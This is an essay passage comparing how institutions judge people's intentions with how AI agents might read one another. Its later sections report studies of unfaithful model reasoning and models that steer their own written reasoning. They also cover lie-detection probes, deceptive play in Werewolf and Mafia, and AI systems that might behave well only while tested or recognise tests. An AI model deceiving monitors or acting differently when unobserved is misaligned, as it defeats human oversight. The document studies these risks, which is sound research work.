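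## How far courts, employers, lenders and states rely on reading people

Judges, managers, lenders and heads of government make decisions about people they hardly know, and many of them believe that meeting someone helps. Researchers can sometimes check this belief against institutions' records. The main questions for each institution are whether its rules call for reading people, whether doing so makes decisions more accurate, and what happened when someone removed or replaced the practice.

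Courts that enforce contracts, banks that use credit scores and inspectors who count missiles rely little on reading people. Secret ballots and sealed bids also largely avoid it. Trials, bail hearings and informal job interviews still rely on it, but its accuracy is a poor reason to do so. Reading people helps most where officials can ask questions and check the answers.

### Contracts and secret intentions

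In December 1952, W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer were drinking in Zehmer's restaurant in Virginia when Lucy offered $50,000 for Zehmer's farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that he had been joking and had only wanted Lucy to admit that he didn't have the money. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court made Zehmer sell. The judges held that a contract depends on what a person's words and actions reasonably convey to the other side, whatever that person privately thinks.

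Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract. A buyer doesn't have to work out whether the seller is sincere, and a seller who regrets a bargain can't escape it by claiming he never meant it. The judges did look for signs that the deal was serious, but only signs that anyone in the restaurant could have observed. The two men had discussed the terms at length, and Zehmer had rewritten the agreement so that his wife could sign it too. The drawback of the rule is that it can bind a seller who was joking, if the joke was convincing. A buyer who knows that the seller is joking can't enforce the deal, so reading people still matters occasionally.

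### Criminal intent

Criminal courts have to consider intention, because it often separates a crime from a mistake. Joseph Morissette collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge wouldn't let the jury treat that as a defence. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1952, because a man who honestly believed the casings had been abandoned had no criminal intent.

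Jurors can usually judge intention from what someone did. In Morissette v. United States, the defendant took spent bomb casings in daylight and made no attempt to hide them, which few thieves would do. In another case, the evidence of intention might be a receipt for poison or a message to an accomplice.

Some states of mind are hard to tell apart even with good evidence. In 2011, Francis Shen and colleagues gave people short descriptions of harmful acts and asked them to judge the state of mind of whoever committed them. They could usually tell deliberate harm from an accident, but they had trouble telling someone who knew he would cause harm from someone who knowingly took a risk. For some offences, legislators have avoided the problem by not requiring intention at all. A driver who does 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone is guilty of speeding even if he thought he was doing 30.

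### How a witness comes across

Courts ask jurors to read witnesses. Under the model instructions for federal juries in the western United States, jurors may consider a witness's manner while testifying, along with the witness's memory, any interest in the outcome, and how well the testimony fits the other evidence. Appeal judges are reluctant to overrule a trial court about who was telling the truth, partly because they didn't see the witnesses testify.

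The legal scholar Olin Guy Wellborn reviewed the experiments in 1991 and concluded that watching a witness doesn't help people judge honesty, and that they might judge it as well or better from a transcript. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis of lie-detection studies, people who saw speakers without hearing them did barely better than guessing.

Some judges have taken this research seriously. In 2018, the English Court of Appeal considered whether a tribunal judge in an asylum case had waited too long after the hearing to write a decision. One traditional objection to such delays is that the judge will forget how a witness came across. Lord Justice Leggatt thought little would be lost, because a witness's manner is an unreliable guide to honesty. He preferred to check whether the testimony was consistent with itself and with the other evidence.

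Max Minzner argued in 2008 that the laboratory studies understate how well jurors detect lies. Jurors hear about motives, see documents and watch lawyers cross-examine witnesses, so they probably do much better than the 54 per cent average for strangers judging lies. This is a good defence of juries and live questioning, but it doesn't support judging witnesses by whether they fidget.

### Judges and bail

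Bail decisions are a better test than trials, because researchers can often find out later whether the judge was right. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York City, the law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would not return to court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York judges with a computer program, using the records of about 750,000 defendants. The program used facts such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record, but had no information about how anyone looked or spoke. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers started with the people whom lenient judges released. The program then picked the riskiest of them to jail, until the total jailed matched that of stricter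 judges with similar cases. The researchers could then check whether the people it picked had in fact missed court.

In one simulation, a policy based on the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 25 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent with no more missed court dates.

They also found that a program that only predicted what judges would usually do in a given case made better decisions than the judges themselves. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual practice therefore made their decisions worse on average. That includes their impressions of the defendant, but also tiredness, mood and the case they had just heard, so the result doesn't show how much harm the impressions did.

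Giving judges a risk score has achieved less than the simulation predicted. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider one. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that they released only slightly more people and gradually returned to their old habits, while missed court dates and new arrests rose. In the simulation the program made the decisions, but Kentucky's judges could overrule the score.

### Defendants' faces

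Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that a defendant's face helps considerably in predicting whether a judge will jail them. They collected 51,751 cases from the North Carolina county that includes Charlotte, and trained a program to predict judges' decisions from police photographs alone. Given one defendant whom a judge had jailed and one whom a judge had released, the program rated the jailed one as more likely to be jailed 62.5 per cent of the time. For a program that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex, the figure was 78 per cent.

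Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of photograph scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent crimes and people arrested for other crimes was only 4.8 points. Sex explained some of the pattern, but race, age and how trustworthy the face looked added little. Ludwig and Mullainathan also found that judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed and people with heavier faces. In a separate experiment, volunteers playing the judge showed the same preferences when the researchers altered the photographs at random, so appearance itself can affect such decisions.

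Judges might be right to use faces if faces revealed who would commit another crime. To test this, Ludwig and Mullainathan compared two relationships:

- When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest was 10 points higher, judges were about 6.1 points more likely to jail him.
- When his score from the photograph was 10 points higher, judges were about 7.0 points more likely to jail him.

If judges used faces only as a guide to risk, 10 more points on the photograph score should therefore go with about 11.4 more points of rearrest risk (7.0 divided by 0.61). Among the defendants whom judges released, the same increase went with only 6.1 more points. For jailed defendants to make up the difference, the link between face and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among those released, which seems implausible. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are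 making a mistake. The photographs did predict rearrest to some extent, though part of that link may exist because police officers react to faces too.

A similar bias may affect death sentences. Wilson and Rule (2015), in *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, had people rate photographs of 742 convicted murderers in Florida, and found that those who looked less trustworthy were more likely to have been sentenced to death rather than to life in prison. They found the same link among people who were later exonerated, so it can't be explained just by guilt showing in people's faces. *Facial Trustworthiness and Criminal Sentencing* (2020) reports several attempts to repeat the result, beginning with the original photographs, and it is safer to treat the link as unsettled. The bail study is stronger evidence, because it covers far more cases and Ludwig and Mullainathan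 checked their main results on 19,009 cases they had set aside until a journal accepted the paper.

### Job interviews

In 1979, the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston take 50 more students. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from interviews. After their training and a year of practice, they had done about as well as the students the school had preferred.

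Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, tell this story and then ask whether interviews can make judgements worse. They had 76 students predict other students' grades for a particular term. The predictors knew each student's courses and previous grades, and the researchers told them that previous grades were the best guide. Each predictor interviewed one student for 20 minutes, choosing their own questions, though some could ask only closed ones. Most also predicted the grades of a student they hadn't met.

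| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades | Chance of picking the better of two students |
|---|---|---|
| Previous grades alone, with no human judgement | 0.65 | 73% |
| Background information, without an interview | 0.61 | 71% |
| Background information and an interview | 0.31 | 60% |

The last column uses the same formula as the earlier estimate for choosing between two faces. The interviews seem to have distracted people from the grades.

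Some of the students had interviewed people who, after a break halfway through, secretly answered at random, saying yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. None of these students noticed, and they found their interviews just as informative as the other students did. In a second experiment, 32 people watched recordings in which every answer was random. Even after the researchers told them that half the recordings contained random answers, 19 thought theirs was genuine.

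There are reasons to be cautious about the finding that interviews make predictions worse. The first experiment covered only five interviewees and seven sets of grades, so a couple of unusual students could have greatly affected the result. In the second, watching an interview did not make predictions worse, though the harm remained when Dana and colleagues combined the two experiments. Few employers also have anything as informative as previous grades that an interview could distract them from.

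Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer against a set standard, predict performance at work better than unstructured ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, recalculated how well various selection methods do this. Employers see the performance only of people they hire, which makes any method look weaker than it is, and Sackett and colleagues think earlier researchers corrected too much for this. In their estimates, structured interviews had the highest correlation with performance of any method, at 0.42, while unstructured interviews had 0.19. An employer choosing the better of two applicants would be right about 64 per cent of the time with a structured interview and 56 per cent with an unstructured one. Other researchers dispute the new corrections,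 but structured interviews also did better under the old ones.

Managers also tend to overrate their own judgement when they overrule a hiring test. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15 per cent longer after the firms began testing. Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, which suggests they weren't acting on useful insights about the applicants.

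### From character to credit scores

The banker J. P. Morgan told a congressional committee in 1912 that he considered a borrower's character before his money or property. Most large lenders now start with a credit score, which a formula calculates from records such as missed payments and existing debts. Like a seller's rating on eBay, the score lets strangers judge someone by his past conduct without meeting him.

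Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin (2013) studied an American company that lent to car buyers. After it adopted credit scoring, its profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the increase came from avoiding risky borrowers, and half from lending more to safe ones. Results at different dealerships also became more alike, which suggests that the score replaced local judgement that had varied in quality.

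Personal impressions can still help lenders predict who will repay. On Prosper, a website where Americans lent money to one another, lenders could see borrowers' photographs and read their appeals. Jefferson Duarte, Stephan Siegel and Lance Young (2012) found that borrowers who looked more trustworthy were more likely to get a loan and less likely to default. These results are more encouraging than those from trust games with cropped photographs. But borrowers chose their own pictures, which could show a wedding ring or a tidy kitchen as well as a face.

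In 2016, Rajkamal Iyer and colleagues found that the interest rates set by lenders on the site predicted default 45 per cent better than borrowers' exact credit scores did. Much of this advantage came from other financial facts on the page, such as existing debts, but some came from softer information. Oded Netzer and colleagues (2019) found that people who later defaulted were more likely to have described hardship, pleaded for help and mentioned God in their loan requests, so a lender moved by such appeals would have favoured riskier borrowers.

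### Watching passengers at airports

In 2007, the U.S. Transportation Security Administration began deploying officers at airports across the country to watch for signs of stress, fear or deception, and to send suspicious passengers for extra checks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2013) that the programme had cost about $900 million and had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports.

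GAO found no good evidence that it worked. An earlier study for the government had found that officers picked out more high-risk passengers, such as people with forged documents, than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers they were checking at random, so they may have searched the others more thoroughly. Some airports sent passengers for extra checks much more often than others, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said some of the signs were subjective. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed with GAO's analysis and rejected its advice to limit funding. A second audit, in 2017, found that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs it was using.

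The number of passengers would make the task very hard even for gifted officers. About 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at these airports in two years. If officers stopped only one harmless passenger in a thousand, they would stop 1.3 million harmless people, and almost none of the people they stopped would be terrorists.

In a trial, Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando (2015) sent people with false stories through international airports. Security agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught fewer than 5 per cent of them, while agents who chatted with passengers and asked unexpected questions about their stories caught 66 per cent. An agent might ask someone who claims to work in a particular town how people get to work there, which a truthful passenger should know.

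### Leaders and inspectors

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938. He wrote to his sister that Hitler looked hard and ruthless but struck him as someone who would keep his word. Six months later, Hitler broke the Munich agreement by sending troops into Prague. Chamberlain could have judged Hitler by his record instead, since Hitler had already broken treaties by sending troops into the Rhineland and annexing Austria. But Britain was short of aircraft and allies, so Chamberlain might have made the same agreement even if he had read Hitler correctly.

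Margaret Thatcher, by contrast, judged Mikhail Gorbachev correctly. She met him in 1984, before he led the Soviet Union, and said that they could do business together. Two famous meetings can't show how often leaders judge each other correctly, and people remember the meetings that turned out to matter.

Leaders act on personal impressions. In *The Personal Touch*, Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue that leaders treat these impressions as credible evidence of sincerity, while scholars have concentrated on costly signals. Leaders also pay attention to costly signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report an experiment with decision makers from the Israeli parliament. The participants saw a leader as more determined if the leader made a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or took an expensive step such as moving troops.

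Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that meeting in person lets leaders convey information and empathise with each other, which makes cooperation more likely. Many theorists give such meetings little weight because leaders have good reasons to lie. Holmes bases his argument partly on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. Such cells might help someone recognise that a hand is reaching for a cup, but that is very different from judging whether a president will honour a treaty next year.

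The defence is more convincing if meetings change what leaders intend. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) focuses on the personal relations that leaders form. In the laboratory, too, conversation seems to help partly because people influence each other and make promises. Leaders who meet can also ask what an ambiguous threat meant, which matters when each side wrongly believes that the other is about to attack.

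Ronald Reagan got on well with Gorbachev, but he liked to quote a Russian proverb that means "trust, but verify". Their 1987 treaty banned a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases and keep watch outside one of its missile factories. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because biological weapons are much harder to detect than missiles.

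Inspectors can make a government's plans less important, even though they can't tell what it plans to do later. Suppose a country would need a year to rebuild its missiles, and inspectors would notice within a month of it starting. Its rival would have at least 11 months to respond, whatever the country intended when it signed the treaty.

### Why people still want to meet

There are better reasons to meet people in person than the belief that it reveals their character. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials must let welfare recipients put their case in person before cutting off their payments. The Court noted that many recipients couldn't write well, and that someone in the room can respond to whatever the official seems to think important. This can make decisions more accurate, mainly because the claimant can read the official and correct any mistakes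 the official makes.

People also think a decision is fairer if they have had a say. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought an experimenter set their work targets more fairly if they could give their opinion, even if he had already decided. For the same reason, a defendant may care about facing the judge who could jail him. A court that nobody thinks is fair will struggle to get people to obey it. But the experiment shows that officials can make people feel heard while ignoring them.

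Employers also have practical reasons to meet applicants, who want to see where they would work and may be more likely to accept an offer afterwards. An employer can get these benefits without letting the meeting affect the choice, but this takes some care, because Dana and colleagues' experiments suggest that impressions are hard to set aside. It would be safer if the people choosing between the applicants hadn't met them.

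## How AI agents compare with people on the same measures

People are poor at reading strangers' intentions, but they usually have records, contracts or courts to help them deal with strangers. Whether AI agents do better than people therefore depends on how much of that help the people in the comparison get.

### Three human baselines

The table compares people with a hypothetical AI agent in three situations. The agent correctly identifies 70 per cent of honest counterparts and 70 per cent of cheats.

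| Human baseline | How well the person does | How the agent compares |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no help | 54% on lies, about 60% on cooperation after a conversation | Better |
| An acquaintance | About the same as a stranger on lies, better on some traits of character | Better at spotting lies, perhaps not at judging character |
| A stranger inside working institutions | About 99% for an eBay buyer who trusts every seller, going by how rarely buyers complain | Much worse |

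Few eBay sellers cheat, partly because cheating would spoil their records, so the buyer is nearly always right to trust them even though she isn't good at reading them. An agent that ignored how rare cheating is and relied on its own reading would do badly. If it judged 70% of cheats and 70% of honest sellers correctly, it would catch 7 of the 10 cheats in a group of 1,000 sellers but also suspect 297 honest ones.

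Each baseline is fair for a different claim. The unaided stranger is the right comparison for the claim that agents can read one another's intentions in a way people can't, because neither the agents nor the people have outside help. For the claim that agents will cooperate better than people do, the right comparison is the stranger inside institutions, because people usually rely on institutions when they cooperate with strangers. The acquaintance is a fair comparison for agents that deal with each other repeatedly, such as two firms' purchasing agents that have traded every day for a year.

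### Reading code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses a move. Suppose Bill and Rose let programs play the cap game for them, and Bill submits this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, give the cap. Otherwise, keep it.*

If Rose submits the same program, both give and each gets 2 points. If she submits anything else, Bill's program keeps his cap, so she gets 1 point at most. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch programs. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. In the ordinary one-shot game, mutual cooperation is never stable in this way.

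Bill's program depends on exact wording, though. If Rose's program uses "hand over the cap" instead of "give the cap", both programs keep their caps, even though Bill and Rose both wanted to cooperate. Two programs that always keep their caps are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Later theorists designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will, whatever its wording, but this works only when the programs are simple enough for such proofs.

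Language models may be able to read code more flexibly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, with first showing that they can approximately interpret other players' programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

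That is far more accurate than people are with faces or conversations. But people had written these programs to follow definite strategies, and the test covered only one kind of opponent. A program that always cooperates with a cooperator might still exploit someone who forgives too easily.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other, and let them rewrite the programs after seeing the opponent's last one. They told some agents to score as highly as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it would help. The deceptive agents took some points from the cooperative ones but didn't do much better than their opponents overall. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had played, much as people rely on records.

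The researchers also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if more successful kinds became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents was stable. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that only maximised their scores displaced both.

### Whether the code shown is the code running

In these experiments, the program that ran was always the one its author had shown. Outside the laboratory, Bill could send Rose a trustworthy program and run a different one. She would need evidence of which program his computer was running, just as she would need evidence that his boiler had broken.

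Some chips can sign a record of the software they have loaded, which would help if she trusts the chip's maker. But proof that one program is running doesn't rule out others running beside it, unless she also knows how much computing power Bill has. He could also replace the program after she checks it. These problems may be solvable, but by methods more like arms inspections than mind-reading. One suggestion is for the two sides to build a new agent together, where both can watch, and let it act for both of them.

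Even genuine code may reveal little about how an agent will behave. Many agents consist of a fairly simple program that sends text to a neural network and carries out whatever comes back. In the cap game, such a program might read:

*Describe the situation to the model. If it answers "give", give the cap. Otherwise, keep it.*

Rose could check every word of this and still not know whether Bill's agent will give its cap. That depends on what Bill has told the agent to do and on billions of numbers inside the network, which nobody can read as a list of rules. Agents that share a base model might predict each other by considering what they would do themselves, but different instructions could make those predictions wrong.

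### Reading stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This written reasoning is easier to understand than the numbers in a network, but it helps an observer only if it reflects what produces the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked how often models mentioned a hint in their reasoning when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39 per cent. People can do just as badly, as none of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mentioned that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

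OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its flagship model, describes related tests in which a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. This monitor did much better when it could read Astra's reasoning than when it saw only Astra's actions and final answers. But at most lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

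Astra's written reasoning was less informative than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the researchers compared longer pieces of reasoning, but it remained in two of the tests. In those two, a planted change affected Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's actions and final answers, however, were more informative than Sol's.

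OpenAI also measured how well models could control their own reasoning when a user asked them to, for example by avoiding certain words. When their reasoning was of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, which are words or parts of words), Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. When one user told Astra not to think about the question, it wrote about sunlight crossing a desk and then gave the right answer.

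Frank's theory depends on emotional expressions being hard to fake, and these figures measure something similar for written reasoning. As long as a model writes its reasoning only for its own use, the text is a cue. If agents began showing their reasoning to one another to win trust, it would become a signal, and a model that can control what reasoning it writes could easily fake it. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a task inside ordinary text about something else. When Astra answered a question while writing about sunlight, it had to give only an official's name, which it could have remembered without written reasoning.

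People could also lose the ability to read AI agents' reasoning. In a 2025 paper they co-wrote, several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all.

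Most of this evidence so far concerns developers monitoring their own models. A supplier's agent negotiating with a customer's agent normally sees only the messages the other side chooses to send.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to detect lies from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. They usually use a probe, a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score for how likely the reply is to be a lie. They fit the formula to replies they have already labelled as honest or deceptive.

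Some probes are very accurate on the kind of text they learned from. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones written by the same models. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and more than 90 per cent of the time on versions trained to reason.

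Even a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time can flag more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. If one reply in 20 were a lie and the probe correctly classified 90 per cent of lies and 90 per cent of honest replies, only 32 per cent of the replies it flagged would be lies.

A bigger problem is that probes may learn something other than honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes. One test asked the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then had to judge "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will label the false answer honest.

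Two similar tests checked whether the probes were responding to how likely an answer was, or to the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The four signs of lying in televised appeals failed on new cases in much the same way. Von Klinski and colleagues also built a new probe that passed all three tests, though passing tests designed by someone else would be more convincing.

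The researchers also had to decide what counts as a lie. A model playing a flat-earther may say that the Earth is flat, which fits the character but contradicts what the model says by default. They counted this as a lie, because a user would be misled either way. An actor who said the same thing on stage would not be lying, so lie detection in models and in people doesn't always measure the same thing.

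A counterpart seldom has access to an agent's activations. A company that shared them might reveal how its model works, and the counterpart would have to trust that they came from the agent it was dealing with. Outside inspectors might get more access, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines how lie detection depends on the access inspectors have.

### Judging what agents say and do

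The closest equivalent to the experiments on people is to have language models judge each other from what they say. Several researchers have used Werewolf for this, a party game in which a few players are secretly on a team of wolves and the others try to identify them.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, collected statements from 150 games that 12 models played in Chinese. Five other models then read single statements and judged whether the speaker was a wolf or an ordinary villager. They were right between 60.8 and 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

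These scores are well above the 54 per cent average for people judging lies, but the tasks differ. Wolves often tell the truth and villagers are often mistaken, so the judges had to identify a speaker's side rather than detect a lie. They had also seen two labelled statements from each side by the same model, whereas people in lie-detection experiments usually get no examples. A closer comparison is with people predicting who will defect after a conversation, who score about 60 per cent, only slightly below the models' range.

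Some of the cues were also fragile. Wolves' seemingly greater use of emotional language came almost entirely from one Chinese word meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence".

Models scored much lower in *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), where they correctly judged whether other players' statements were deceptive 52 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the judgments were scored against the speakers' own private reports, and villagers reported 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive. The paper also gives the total number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another.

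Models may be better at lying than at catching lies. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), language models played 35 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, and the mafia members were consistently harder to detect than in games played by people. If agents get better at hiding their intentions as fast as they get better at reading others, they won't become any easier for each other to read.

Predicting moves from past behaviour seems to work better. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models forecast each other's moves in simulated nuclear crises, using an escalation scale where all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average and Gemini's by 149. The models did well mainly because they considered their opponents' reputations, but they were sometimes badly wrong at the most important moments, which an average error can hide. In one case, a player signalled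 a move worth 175 points and then made one worth 850.

### What people have that agents may lack

People show some of their feelings involuntarily, whereas an agent composes every message it sends. Strangers learn so little from one another's expressions that agents may not lose much by lacking them, though Frank would regard this as a serious loss.

A more important difference is that each person has one body and one lasting identity, so someone who cheats his neighbours can't easily take on a new identity. An agent can run as a thousand copies under different names, and its owner can give it new instructions or replace the model behind it overnight.

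Reputation is harder to sustain when cheats can change their names. In the earlier example of £10 favours, cooperation can survive if people know 30 per cent of records, because the threshold is 20 per cent. But if cheats can appear under a new name half the time, people recognise them only 15 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold, so cheating pays again.

It is also unclear whose track record should count. A model that has always dealt honestly for one owner may cheat for another who tells it to, and an updated version may behave differently under the same name. The obvious solution is to attach the record to the owner, who has a bank account and an address. The other party then relies on what it knows about the owner and the courts, much as a shopper relies on a shop rather than a particular cashier.

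A person who commits fraud can lose money, friends and years of freedom, and usually cares about all three. The threat of being shut down deters an AI agent only if its decisions take that risk into account, and nobody can fine an agent that owns nothing. Fining its owner works as a deterrent only if the owner can control what the agent does.

### Repeated tests and the King Lear problem

In some ways, agents are easier to test than people. A tester can put an agent in the same situation hundreds of times, each time with a fresh copy that doesn't remember the earlier tests, which is impossible with a prospective business partner. If an agent would cheat one time in 100, 300 independent tests would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. The tester can also change one detail at a time, such as the amount of money at stake, to see what makes the agent cheat.

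Test results for one agent apply to other copies with the same model and instructions, so many counterparts can use the same set of tests. An agent's computer can also log every message and action, whereas people have to rely on memory and gossip. A counterpart still needs a reason to believe that the agent's owner hasn't edited the logs or tested a different agent.

Another limit of tests is that an AI system might behave well while people can shut it down or modify it, and differently once they can't. Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes. In Shakespeare's play, two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is deciding who will get his kingdom, and treat him with contempt once they have it.

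Karnofsky compares AI systems that might behave well only when tested to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by testing cars on the road, but nobody can safely test what an AI system would do with a real chance to take power from people.

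The club treasurers who would steal £80,000 but not £50 present the same problem. Testers have one advantage with agents because they can simulate the £80,000. But the test works only if the agent can't tell the money isn't real. OpenAI says the results of its own safety tests on Astra need careful interpretation, partly because models can sometimes recognise a test.

An agent's behaviour can change even if it was never pretending. MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, describes such a system, which gets better at working things out until it discovers something its developers had hoped it wouldn't. Likewise, a treasurer might be sincerely honest for ten years and then notice that nobody checks the accounts.

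### Whether more transparency helps

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine claims that transparent programs can cooperate where classical game theory predicts they won't. This is true of programs such as Bill's, but researchers disagree about how far it extends to other programs and games.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that programs that can read each other completely may still surprise their designers. Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program that gives its cap unless it can prove that the other program will keep its own. If the programs can search long enough for a proof, both keep their caps, even though the rule sounds friendly.

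The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs keep their caps". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and keep its cap, which would make the statement true. The programs can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they can prove the statement, and both keep their caps. By the same reasoning, if each program instead keeps its cap unless it can prove that the other will give, both give.

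Experiments with learning agents have also had mixed results. In a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter, cooperation between transparent learning agents depended on the game, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the study as evidence that such agents don't settle on cooperation. Agents that could anticipate how the other would learn cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They had much more trouble in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If each driver can see the other's plans, each has a reason to commit first to driving straight, and both may crash. Transparency therefore seems to help more when two agents need to trust each other than when they are competing for the better outcome.

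Transparency can also help agents cooperate in ways that harm everyone else. If two sellers' agents could verify each other's promises, they could verify a promise to keep prices high. This is one reason some markets depend on concealment.

Finally, both programs have to be readable. Suppose Rose can read Bill's program but he can't read hers. If his program gives away its cap whatever she does, she will keep hers and get 3 points while he gets nothing. If his program keeps its cap, each gets 1. A firm therefore gains nothing in this game by revealing its agent's code to a partner that keeps its own code secret.
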